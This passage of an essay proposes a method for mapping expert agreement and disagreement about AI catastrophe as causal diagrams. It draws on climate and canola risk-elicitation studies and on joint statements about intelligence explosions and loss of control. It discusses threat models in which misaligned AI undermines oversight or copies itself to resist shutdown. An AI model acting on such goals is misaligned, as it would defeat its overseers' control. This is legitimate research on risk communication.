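But signers commit to very little when they agree that something "could" happen. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), apparently describing the same interviews, reports that all but two thought automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. A claim that 23 of 25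 researchers accept may be true and important, but we can't learn much from it about where they disagree.

The choice of signers limits the evidence further. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* points out that Yann LeCun took no part in the paper. All 22 authors were willing to call preparing for an intelligence explosion an urgent priority. Their agreement shows that people who take the scenario seriously can describe it the same way. The joint article of 2025 has the advantage that its signers hold opposing views.

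### Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report

A wider range of people worked on *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second international review of AI risks, which grew out of a 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. More than 100 experts helped with it. Kapoor was one of the writers, Narayanan and Hinton were senior advisers, and Lifland and Garfinkel were informal reviewers.

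The report defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes and adopts this definition. According to a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, this outcome is more likely if AI systems are misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society.

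This gives two nodes and an arrow with a plus sign. ASIS International says the report's experts are widely split on likelihood, with some calling loss of control implausible and others finding it sufficiently likely. They could be disagreeing about probabilities within a shared structure, or about the structure itself. An expert who calls the outcome implausible may think misaligned systems are rare, that people will always be able to stop them, or that AI won't have goals at all. The first two views differ from a worried expert's in their probabilities, whereas the third would remove a node.

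The rule for combining causes is also incomplete, because the link from misalignment doesn't make misalignment necessary. Another joint text, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), separates an AI system's capability to undermine control from its propensity to do so. A system with only one of these wouldn't take control from people. The text also includes a second route, in which people could lose control by deliberately releasing a highly agentic system. In a causal model with this route, people could lose control even if the AI's designers made no mistake about its goals.

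The causal chain also stops at loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* treats the definition as limited to scenarios that pose catastrophic or existential risk, but notes in a footnote that even an irreversible loss of control won't always lead to extinction or catastrophe. Experts who accept the definition can still disagree about what would happen after a loss of control.

Contributing to the report is also weaker evidence of agreement than signing the other two documents. Bengio and colleagues explain that twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback. The writers had full discretion over the content and used reviewers' comments where they thought it appropriate, so a reviewer could object to the account of loss of control, fail to change it and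 still be listed as a contributor. According to a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of Bengio, the chair, or of any writer, adviser or government.

The report is also not fully independent of the paper on an intelligence explosion. Eight of that paper's 22 authors, including Hinton and Bengio, contributed to the report as chair, advisers, writers or reviewers. If the two texts describe loss of control similarly, that is partly because some of the same people worked on both.

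### What vague wording can hide

Joint authors have a reason to choose words that everyone can accept. If a term is loose enough, each author can take it to mean a different event, and their signatures then hide a disagreement about the nodes of the causal model. One sentence from each document shows how easily this can happen.

Kapoor and colleagues agree that "if rapid AI capability improvements were to occur in secret, this would be dangerous". One signer might imagine a superintelligence that nobody outside the company knows about, while another might imagine a company quietly building a much better tool for breaking into computers. The sentence is true on both readings, and so is the reason they give for it, that secrecy prevents oversight and coordination. The signers share the causal link from secrecy to weaker oversight, but the sentence leaves open how capable the hidden AI is and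 what harm it does.

The sentence from the Safety Report, which begins "Loss of control becomes more likely if AI systems are 'misaligned'", is less precise. Developers, users and society often want different things. An AI that helps a terrorist follows its user's intentions but violates society's, so it could count as misaligned or not. "Extremely costly" has no threshold either. A program that spreads between computers and costs $10 billion to remove might meet the definition of loss of control for one expert, while another has in mind the permanent end of human power.

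The word "control" has the same problem throughout this literature. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes existing work for often failing to define control or explain what people lose. Some sources describe the loss as a failure of human oversight, and others as AI actively undermining control. The paper argues that people can also lose control when AI causes enough disruption, even if no AI gains control. An expert who expects chaos and one who expects a takeover could both accept the Safety Report's sentence.

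Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration "compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less". That definition covers a huge range of speeds. Two years of progress in 11 months is about twice the normal speed, while ten years of progress in one month is 120 times as fast as normal. Governments might have time to react to the first but almost certainly not to the second.

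Other people have used "intelligence explosion" for a different event. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* reports that 53% of respondents in the 2023 AI Impacts survey thought an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely. That survey asked about technological progress in general becoming more than ten times faster in less than five years. Someone could expect AI software to improve that quickly but think that experiments, factories and regulation would slow everything else. Chan and colleagues mention this possibility, so their signers can't be counted as agreeing with the survey's majority.

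### Defining the terms and asking again

Because the signers are available to answer more questions, researchers could fix vague wording by replacing each disputed term with a definition and asking all the signers whether they still accept the sentence. The joint article shows that this can work. It defines "strong AGI" because people meant different things by the term, and Kapoor and Narayanan then explain how their own idea of AGI differs. Both groups still accepted the second claim, with a clear account of what they still dispute.

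Researchers could give the Safety Report's contributors possible cases of loss of control, such as the program that costs $10 billion to remove, an AI that runs a country's power grid so thoroughly that switching it off would cause months of blackouts, and an AI that takes power from every government. The contributors would say which cases count as loss of control, what would make each more likely and whether it would lead to catastrophe. For an intelligence explosion, the question could specify that AI progress becomes ten times as fast and stays that fast for a year.

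Precise wording won't remove every misunderstanding. Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration seemed to imagine different events even when their questions had detailed criteria. Some experts might also refuse to sign a more precise joint statement. The statement would then be shorter, but if they gave their reasons, readers would learn which nodes and links they had never agreed on.

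## A reference model that marks what experts dispute

A joint statement can leave out whatever its signers dispute, but a reference model can't safely do the same, because leaving out an arrow amounts to denying the link. If the model instead includes every arrow that some experts believe in, a lay person who doubts one of those links will appear to be wrong, even if half the experts share the doubt. Researchers can avoid both problems by drawing the disputed arrows and marking them as disputed.

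### How researchers handled disagreement about other risks

Some of the people who developed the mental-models approach used it to study beliefs about climate change. For *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*, Bostrom, Morgan and colleagues (1994) interviewed lay people. (The first author is Ann Bostrom, not Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*.) The interviewees generally thought global warming was bad and highly likely, but they tended to confuse the greenhouse effect with the loss of ozone in the upper atmosphere.

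In the second part of *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*, Read, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) used such interviews to write a questionnaire, which they gave to two groups of well-educated lay people. Few respondents appreciated that *if* significant global warming occurs, the main cause will be an increase in carbon dioxide. Because this is conditional, someone who thought warming unlikely could still know its main cause, and experts could agree on the right answer without agreeing on the probability of warming. In *Now what do people know about global climate change?*, Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues (2010) compared the survey's results from 1992 with data from 2009.

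A questionnaire about AI could use the same wording: "If AI systems ever pursue goals that conflict with human survival, would competition between companies make them easier or harder to stop?" An expert who puts the risk at 0.1% and one who puts it at 50% can give the same answer.

Conditional wording doesn't help when researchers want the probabilities themselves. M. Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed climate scientists for a study published in 1995, and the scientists' probabilities diverged. *Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty* (Morgan 2003) shows some of the results, with a separate plot for each scientist's estimate of how much the Earth would warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Each plot includes a mean, a median and a range, so readers can see who disagrees with whom and by how much.

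In a 1996 paper, Keith considered when to combine expert judgments. The US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP) cites the paper in *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a public review draft that advises analysts to work out what follows from each expert's view and check whether the differences matter for the decision. Experts aren't a random sample scattered around the truth, so one outlier may be right and everyone else wrong, and an average would hide that possibility.

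Krayer von Krauss, Casman and Small (2004), in *Elicitation of Expert Judgments of Uncertainty in the Risk Assessment*, went further by letting experts correct a diagram. They interviewed seven experts on canola, a kind of rapeseed, about a genetically modified variety that survives a particular weedkiller. The fear was that stray plants, or hybrids with wild relatives, would become weeds that farmers couldn't easily kill. A US government agency had concluded that the crop wouldn't harm farming.

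*Uncertainty in policy relevant sciences* (Krayer von Krauss, 2006) describes interviews that started from an influence diagram inferred from the agency's published assessment. The interviewers asked each expert whether the diagram left out anything important or contained anything superfluous. They would have treated disagreement as a sign of competing models.

Most of the experts thought the diagram was complete, and nobody wanted to remove anything. But one expert pointed out that pollen from other modified varieties was contaminating seed, so farmers could end up with plants that survive two weedkillers. When the interviewers asked later experts about this, they agreed it was happening more and more often. Another expert thought the crop might be so profitable that farmers would plant more canola, which needs more chemicals than cereals do.

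The contamination example is a good argument against just polling experts on a finished diagram. Only one expert thought of it unprompted, but others accepted it once they heard it. Perhaps the experts deleted nothing because people find it easier to add to a drawing than to remove something, especially when the drawing comes from a government report.

The experts accepted the diagram but still rated the evidence differently. Their overall scores for the evidence on how well the hybrids would survive and reproduce ranged from 0.25 to 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Krayer von Krauss reports the lowest, average and highest score for each part of the evidence, so readers can see the disagreement.

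### Rules for drawing the diagram

The rules proposed here for a diagram of AI risk are based on these precedents but are not established practice. The first step is to sort experts into camps by their published estimates, for example below 1%, from 1% to 10%, and above 10%.

| Mark | When to use it | What to record about a lay person |
|---|---|---|
| Solid arrow | At least 90% of each camp accept the link with the same sign | An error if the person denies the link or reverses its sign |
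| Dashed arrow | Some experts accept the link and others deny it | Which side the person takes |
| Dashed arrow with ± | Experts disagree about the sign | Which sign the person gives |
| Crossed-out arrow | At least 90% of each camp deny the link | An error if the person asserts the link |
| No arrow | Nobody has asked the experts about the link | Only that the person mentioned it |

The threshold applies to each camp separately because a large camp could otherwise outvote a small one. If 90 worried experts and 10 skeptics were pooled, a link could reach 90% agreement without the support of a single skeptic. The 90% figure is a matter of judgment, chosen so that a link can pass if a few experts reject it, but not if a whole school of thought does.

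A crossed-out arrow helps identify misconceptions. If experts in every camp deny that an AI system must be conscious to be dangerous, a lay person who believes it must be is mistaken. The researchers can't call that belief a mistake if nobody has asked the experts, however odd it sounds to them.

Any expert can propose a link, as the canola expert did with contaminated seed, and the others then judge it. They need to be able to say that a link is outside their expertise. The experts who took part in *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, wanted this option, which they considered very different from answering with "very low confidence". A machine-learning researcher who knows nothing about arms control shouldn't count for or against a link between treaties and hasty deployment.

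Experts must also accept a link only if they think the effect is large enough to matter. The threshold could be that the first event changes the probability of the second by at least 10% in relative terms, for example from 1% to 1.1%.

### Building a small model

We can build a small diagram from the areas that the skeptical and concerned forecasters argued about in 2023. Its solid and dashed lines are illustrative, because we based them on what experts have said elsewhere and no panel has approved them.

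The first node is *powerful AI* by 2100, in the sense used in the adversarial collaboration. The last is *catastrophe*, meaning that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. We need a node between them for *capacity to do harm*, meaning that some AI system could kill or overpower most people, either on its own or as someone's weapon. Powerful AI makes this capacity more likely, and the capacity makes catastrophe more likely.

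*Dangerous goals* means that some powerful AI systems pursue goals that would lead them to kill or disempower people, out of hostility or indifference. Such goals make catastrophe more likely. *Effective response* means that developers, governments or the public prevent dangerous systems or stop them in time, which makes catastrophe less likely. *Competition* between developers weakens the response, and *visible danger*, such as a serious accident, strengthens it.

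| Link | Sign | Line | What experts dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful AI → capacity to do harm | + | Solid | – |
| 2. Capacity to do harm → catastrophe | + | Solid | – |
| 3. Dangerous goals → catastrophe | + | Solid | – |
| 4. Effective response → catastrophe | − | Solid | – |
| 5. Competition → effective response | − | Solid | – |
| 6. Visible danger → effective response | + | Solid | – |
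| 7. Powerful AI → dangerous goals | ± | Dashed | Whether greater capability makes such goals more or less likely |
| 8. Dangerous goals → capacity to do harm | + | Dashed | Whether systems with such goals would gather power to achieve them |
| 9. Powerful AI → effective response | ± | Dashed | Whether AI helps people stop dangerous systems or makes oversight fail |
| 10. Powerful AI → catastrophe | + | Dashed | Whether rapid change could ruin society without dangerous goals or any one system able to overpower people |

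Experts dispute the sign of the arrow from powerful AI to dangerous goals, but neither side wants to delete the arrow. Many worried experts consider the sign positive, while Wallace's objection to Carlsmith's argument would make it negative.

Climate scientists have had the same kind of dispute. Morgan asks whether doubling carbon dioxide would increase or decrease rain and snow at middle latitudes. He treats this as uncertainty about the model's form (how the world works) rather than about a number within it. Two experts may both be sure that warming affects rainfall but disagree about the direction.

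The solid line for competition is the most open to dispute. Some experts might say that companies compete partly by making safer products, and if enough experts said so, the line would have to be dashed. The small model also leaves out the causes of visible danger, because including them would require separate nodes for earlier and later AI systems.

Arrows don't show whether catastrophe needs both dangerous goals and the capacity to do harm. Carlsmith's argument requires both. Someone who fears terrorists with AI thinks the capacity is enough, because the terrorists already have the goals. Logic gates can show this difference, and some figures in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* combine the gates of a fault tree with the arrows of an influence diagram. The small model would have a dashed gate before catastrophe, labeled "both needed?" This gate doesn't count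 toward the scores below.

### Adding numbers without mixing them up

The diagram should give a separate range for each camp next to each node. For powerful AI by 2100, the final medians in the adversarial collaboration were 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. For existential catastrophe, they were 0.12% and 20%, though that study's definition was narrower than the one used here. The other nodes have to stay blank until someone asks experts about them using these definitions.

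Words such as "likely" would be no substitute for numerical probabilities. In 1997, Morgan asked the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's science advisers what probabilities they would attach to "likely". The lowest probability that counted as "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude between members, and some members called probabilities "likely" that others called "not likely".

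Ranges can still mislead readers who multiply their ends. Suppose one expert gives dangerous goals a 90% chance and a failed response a 10% chance, while another gives them 10% and 90%. Each expert puts the chance of both at 9%. Multiplying the low ends gives 1% and multiplying the high ends gives 81%, but neither expert believes either figure. Any calculation should therefore use one expert's probabilities throughout the diagram before moving on to the next expert's, as the CCSP draft recommends.

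### Coding what people say

Suppose interviewers ask lay people how AI might cause a catastrophe and get the three invented answers below.

| Answer | Link in the diagram | No counterpart | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We would just switch it off" | Effective response → catastrophe (solid) | – | Could anything prevent people from doing that? |
| "It will come to hate us" | Powerful AI → dangerous goals (dashed), with a plus sign | Hatred as the source of the danger | Could it harm people without hating them? |
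| "Companies are racing each other" | None until the person says what follows | – | What does the race lead to? |

The person who would "just" switch the AI off has named a link that experts agree on, because a successful shutdown is an effective response. "Just" implies that a shutdown would be easy, which experts dispute. The coder should credit the link and note the person's confidence, but not record an error. If the person adds that an AI might first copy itself to other computers, the coder can add link 8, since the AI would be gathering the means to resist.

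Someone who says "It will come to hate us" is taking one side on whether more powerful AI is more likely to have dangerous goals. The coder records the side without calling it right or wrong. Hatred itself isn't in the diagram, because the definition of dangerous goals also covers indifference. Several of the worried forecasters in 2023 thought indifference was the real danger, so the speaker may be missing something important. The speaker's answer to the follow-up question would show whether they think hatred is necessary or were only giving an example. If they also say that the hatred would lead the AI to kill people, they have named link 3.

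The person who mentions the race has named a node but not a link. If they add that companies will skip safety tests, they have named the agreed link from competition to a weaker response. They might instead say that the race will make AI cheaper, which is probably true but isn't about catastrophe. A coder who assumed the first meaning from the mention alone would credit them with an argument they never made.

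If somebody says that a truly intelligent machine would know better than to harm people, the coder records that the person gives link 7 a minus sign, as some experts do. If the diagram showed only the worried experts' view, the coder would mark this as an error. The coder does mark an error when somebody says that no future AI could do more damage than today's chatbots, because that contradicts the first solid link.

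### What the marks do to the scores

The simplest score is the percentage of the diagram's links that a person names. The small model has six agreed links and four disputed ones, and the score can include or exclude the disputed ones.

| Invented person | Agreed links named | Disputed links named | Score on the full model | Score on the agreed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 50% | 67% |
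| Ben | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 60% | 100% |
| Carla | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% |
| David | 2 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 50% | 33% |

Ben and Carla both know everything the experts agree on. When scored against the full model, Ben loses 40 points for not mentioning ideas that many experts reject. He may never have heard of them, or he may have considered and rejected them.

Ana and David get the same score on the full model, although Ana knows twice as many of the agreed links. David might have seen a film in which a machine gathers power but never thought about governments or competition. A communicator would want to tell them different things.

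With only six links, one remark changes a person's score by 17 percentage points, so small differences between individuals mean little. The share of the whole sample that names each link is more reliable, and more useful to somebody writing a leaflet. A separate tally can show how many people mention each disputed link and which side they take. The coders also need to record whether a person denied a link or just didn't mention it.

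### A consensus that doesn't exist

A diagram with six solid arrows could suggest to readers that experts largely agree about AI risk, when some put the risk at nearly zero and others above 50%. Summaries of expert opinion have understated disagreement before. The flame-retardant study notes that experts' opinions are often more diverse than consensus documents report. The CCSP draft compares individual experts' estimates of how airborne particles affect the climate with the summary by the UN's climate panel, and suggests that the summary may be overconfident.

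Morgan also warns that purely verbal discussion can easily hide important differences in what experts think about mechanisms and quantities. The same worry applies to any diagram without numbers. Two experts might both accept the arrow from competition to a weaker response, even if one thinks competition doubles the chance of failure and the other thinks it adds a tenth.

The dashed lines and separate ranges answer part of this objection, provided that nobody removes them. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin (2017), in *Informing public perceptions about climate change*, say that effective communication should be truthful, brief, relevant, clear and tested. A designer trying to be brief will be tempted to print only the solid arrows, which would make the diagram shorter and clearer but no longer truthful about the experts' views.

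Dashed lines can also mislead, because a link that 5 of 40 experts reject may look the same as one that 20 reject. Readers could then mistake a small minority for half the field. Printing the number of experts on each side next to the arrow would help. Researchers could then show the diagram to lay readers and ask how far apart they think the experts' estimates are. If most readers say "close together", the design has failed.

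### Whether the agreed part is too thin

Experts can agree on some of the six links without sharing much of a causal model, because those links are unsurprising. An *effective* response makes catastrophe less likely almost by definition, and more powerful AI can presumably do more harm.

But a link that is obvious to experts can still be new to the public. The role of carbon dioxide is one of the most basic facts in climate science, yet the well-educated people whom Read and colleagues questioned understood it poorly. Researchers can find out with a few dozen interviews whether many lay people don't know the agreed part. It is worth teaching if most people talk only about hatred or consciousness, but too thin to be worth teaching if nearly everyone names competition, capacity and response without prompting.

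A test can also include the disputed links if it asks whether experts agree about them. Interviewers could ask, "Do experts agree that more capable AI is more likely to have dangerous goals?" The right answer is no, whichever side turns out to be correct. People can learn this whether they are certain that AI will turn on us or certain that it won't.

With looser definitions, experts would agree on more of the model, but the agreed part would be useless as a test because any lay interviewee would be bound to name such vague links.

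### Which gaps matter most

A leaflet writer has room for only a few points and can't choose them from the structure alone, because the choice depends on numbers that experts dispute. In the adversarial collaboration, AI that kills people on purpose accounted for about 77% of the concerned group's summed medians for extinction before 2100, but about a third of the skeptics'. A writer who trusted the concerned group would explain dangerous goals first, while one who trusted the skeptics might start with accidents and misuse.

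The canola study suggests a way to make such priorities explicit. The experts rated each part of the diagram from 0 to 1 for how uncertain it was (L) and for how much a change in it would affect the conclusion (S). Krayer von Krauss then calculated the influence of that uncertainty:

I = √(L × S)

A part with an uncertainty of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.1 has an influence of 0.3. A part with an uncertainty of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.8 has an influence of about 0.63, so it deserves more attention even though experts know more about it.

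When there was time, the interviewers also gave each expert 100 poker chips and asked how many they would spend on removing the uncertainty from each part. They used the chips to check whether the experts' ratings were consistent. AI researchers could adapt the exercise by having experts spend chips on the links lay people most need to understand. The figures below are invented.

| Agreed link | Concerned experts | Skeptical experts | Average | Lower of the two |
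|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous goals → catastrophe | 40 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Competition → effective response | 25 | 20 | 22.5 | 20 |
| Capacity to do harm → catastrophe | 15 | 30 | 22.5 | 15 |
| Visible danger → effective response | 10 | 25 | 17.5 | 10 |
| The other two links | 10 | 15 | 12.5 | 10 |

Ranking the links by the average of the two camps' chips puts dangerous goals first, but the skeptics would consider most of the space given to that link wasted. Ranking them by the lower of the two camps' figures puts competition first, because both camps think it matters. The lower figure is probably better for a writer who wants a leaflet that neither side regards as propaganda.

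Experts who think a path is improbable will spend few chips on it, so their probabilities still affect the decision. But the chips also show where the two sets of priorities overlap. Experts can sometimes agree on priorities even when the outcome is very uncertain. All 14 climate scientists interviewed for *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories* (Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues, 2010) ranked the behavior of clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty about future temperatures. If AI experts' priorities didn't overlap, the writer would have to say whose priorities the leaflet follows.

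### One model or two

Researchers could avoid dashed lines by drawing one reference model for each camp. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, supports this approach. It suggests that large differences between experts may reflect different schools of thought, and that it may be best to analyze their judgments separately. Morgan similarly recommends that analysts work through each rival model if they can spell them all out.

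Each of the two models would be coherent. For example, a skeptic's beliefs about goals would appear with the same skeptic's beliefs about how society responds. Readers would also not mistake the two models for a consensus. But having two models becomes a problem when a lay person has to be compared with them.

Suppose the skeptical model contains eight links: the six agreed links, link 7 with a minus sign, and link 9 with a plus sign. The concerned model contains all ten links, with a plus sign on link 7 and a minus sign on link 9. Ana named four of the agreed links and one disputed link, that powerful AI would help people stop rogue systems.

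| Standard | Ana's score |
|---|---|
| Agreed part of the single model | 4 of 6, or 67% |
| Skeptical model | 5 of 8, or 63% |
| Concerned model | 4 of 10, or 40%, with one error |

Ana's answers are the same in every row. A campaigner who wanted to show that the public is ignorant of the danger could report 40%, and a company that wanted to show that the public understands AI could report 63%. Reporting both figures would be honest, but it wouldn't tell a communicator whether Ana has anything to learn about link 9.

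There may also be more than two camps. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration didn't all share one model, and experts who put the risk between 1% and 10% might not fit either camp. Two diagrams would then hide disagreements within each camp, just as one unmarked diagram hides disagreements between them.

A single marked diagram can supply both models if its makers record which experts accept each dashed arrow. To get the skeptical model, a reader can keep the solid arrows and the dashed arrows that skeptics accept. Merging two separately drawn diagrams into one is harder, because they may use different nodes, and then nobody can tell which parts match.

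A single diagram is therefore the better starting point, but only if the experts share definitions. If one camp uses "catastrophe" to mean extinction and the other uses it to mean any permanent loss of control, and neither will adopt the other's definition, researchers should draw two diagrams. They also need a way to include experts who reject the exercise. Blake, who distrusted the concerned group's whole "logic train", might accept every arrow and still think the diagram is of little use for predicting the future. He could sign it with that reservation or refuse, and the researchers should publish the number of refusals.

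### A study in which experts sign the diagram

The largest weakness of the small model is that nobody has asked the experts whether they accept it. In none of the AI studies described so far did experts from across the range of probabilities draw and sign a shared diagram. Koçak and colleagues say an advantage of their podcast analysis is that it works "without requiring access to the disputants themselves". The method takes few resources and covers many people, and the premises they extracted would make a good list of candidate nodes, but guests who never saw the arguments extracted from their interviews can't have approved them.

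They also conclude, from their own results and those of the adversarial collaboration, that people who disagree about AI risk differ mainly over causal models, forecasts, and what intelligence and control are, and less over morals. If that is right, a diagram with carefully defined nodes is a suitable way to show what they dispute.

A study designed for this purpose would recruit perhaps 40 experts with published estimates from near zero to near certainty, including people in the middle. They should come from machine learning, security, economics and government as well as AI safety, and no single funder or network should choose them. The sample needn't be random, since the aim is to find every serious view rather than to count how common each is.

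Each expert would first draw a diagram alone, on a blank page, given only an agreed definition of catastrophe. Working alone protects unusual opinions from group pressure. The blank page avoids a possible problem with the canola study, where experts may have accepted the diagram partly because it was already there.

The researchers would then merge the drawings, settle the definitions with the experts and send back a combined list of proposed links. They can't ask about every possible pair, because 20 nodes make 190 pairs, which would take almost 16 hours at five minutes each. Judging only the links in the drawings would take about three hours and 20 minutes if there are 40 different ones. This is a normal amount of work, since Morgan expects an expert interview on a moderately detailed topic to last several hours and the preparation to take several months.

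For each link, the expert would choose between plus, minus, no real effect and "outside my expertise". The question has to ask whether the second event would become more likely if somebody made the first happen and changed nothing else. Otherwise experts may accept a causal link when the first event is only a warning sign of the second. Interviewers should also ask experts who deny a link to explain how it could turn out to exist, and those who accept it to explain how it could turn out not to. According to the CCSP draft, such questions can be quite effective against overconfidence, while general warnings about it have little or no effect.

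The experts would meet only after that. Studies of earthquake hazards offer a useful format, in which panel members evaluate several views instead of defending their own, and advocates of each view come to argue with them. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of risks to New Zealand bays, suggests that group work would make the experts more consistent but less certain. They may reasonably become less certain after hearing a good counterargument, but they might also give in to the loudest person in the room. Keeping their earlier, private answers would let the researchers see who changed their answers and ask why.

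Each expert would then sign each link in the diagram and write down any reservations. The signatures would be public, but the probabilities could stay anonymous so that nobody has to defend an extreme number to colleagues.

The experts would give their probabilities last, because an expert who has already announced a risk of 0.1% has a reason to reject arrows that make that number look too low, and one who has announced 90% has a reason to add arrows. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a suitable procedure for this stage. Experts answer anonymously over several rounds, and after each round a facilitator sends them a summary of the group's answers and reasons. The paper also recommends Bayesian methods, which would let researchers update the experts' estimates with new evidence, such as test results from a new model.

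The researchers would also use the probabilities to check the signatures. Suppose an expert signs off on a plus sign for the arrow from competition to a failed response, then gives a failed response a 20% chance with or without competition. Either the expert doesn't accept the arrow or has misunderstood one of the questions, and the interviewer should go back and find out which. If many solid arrows fail this check in one camp, the researchers should redraw them as dashed before scoring any lay people.
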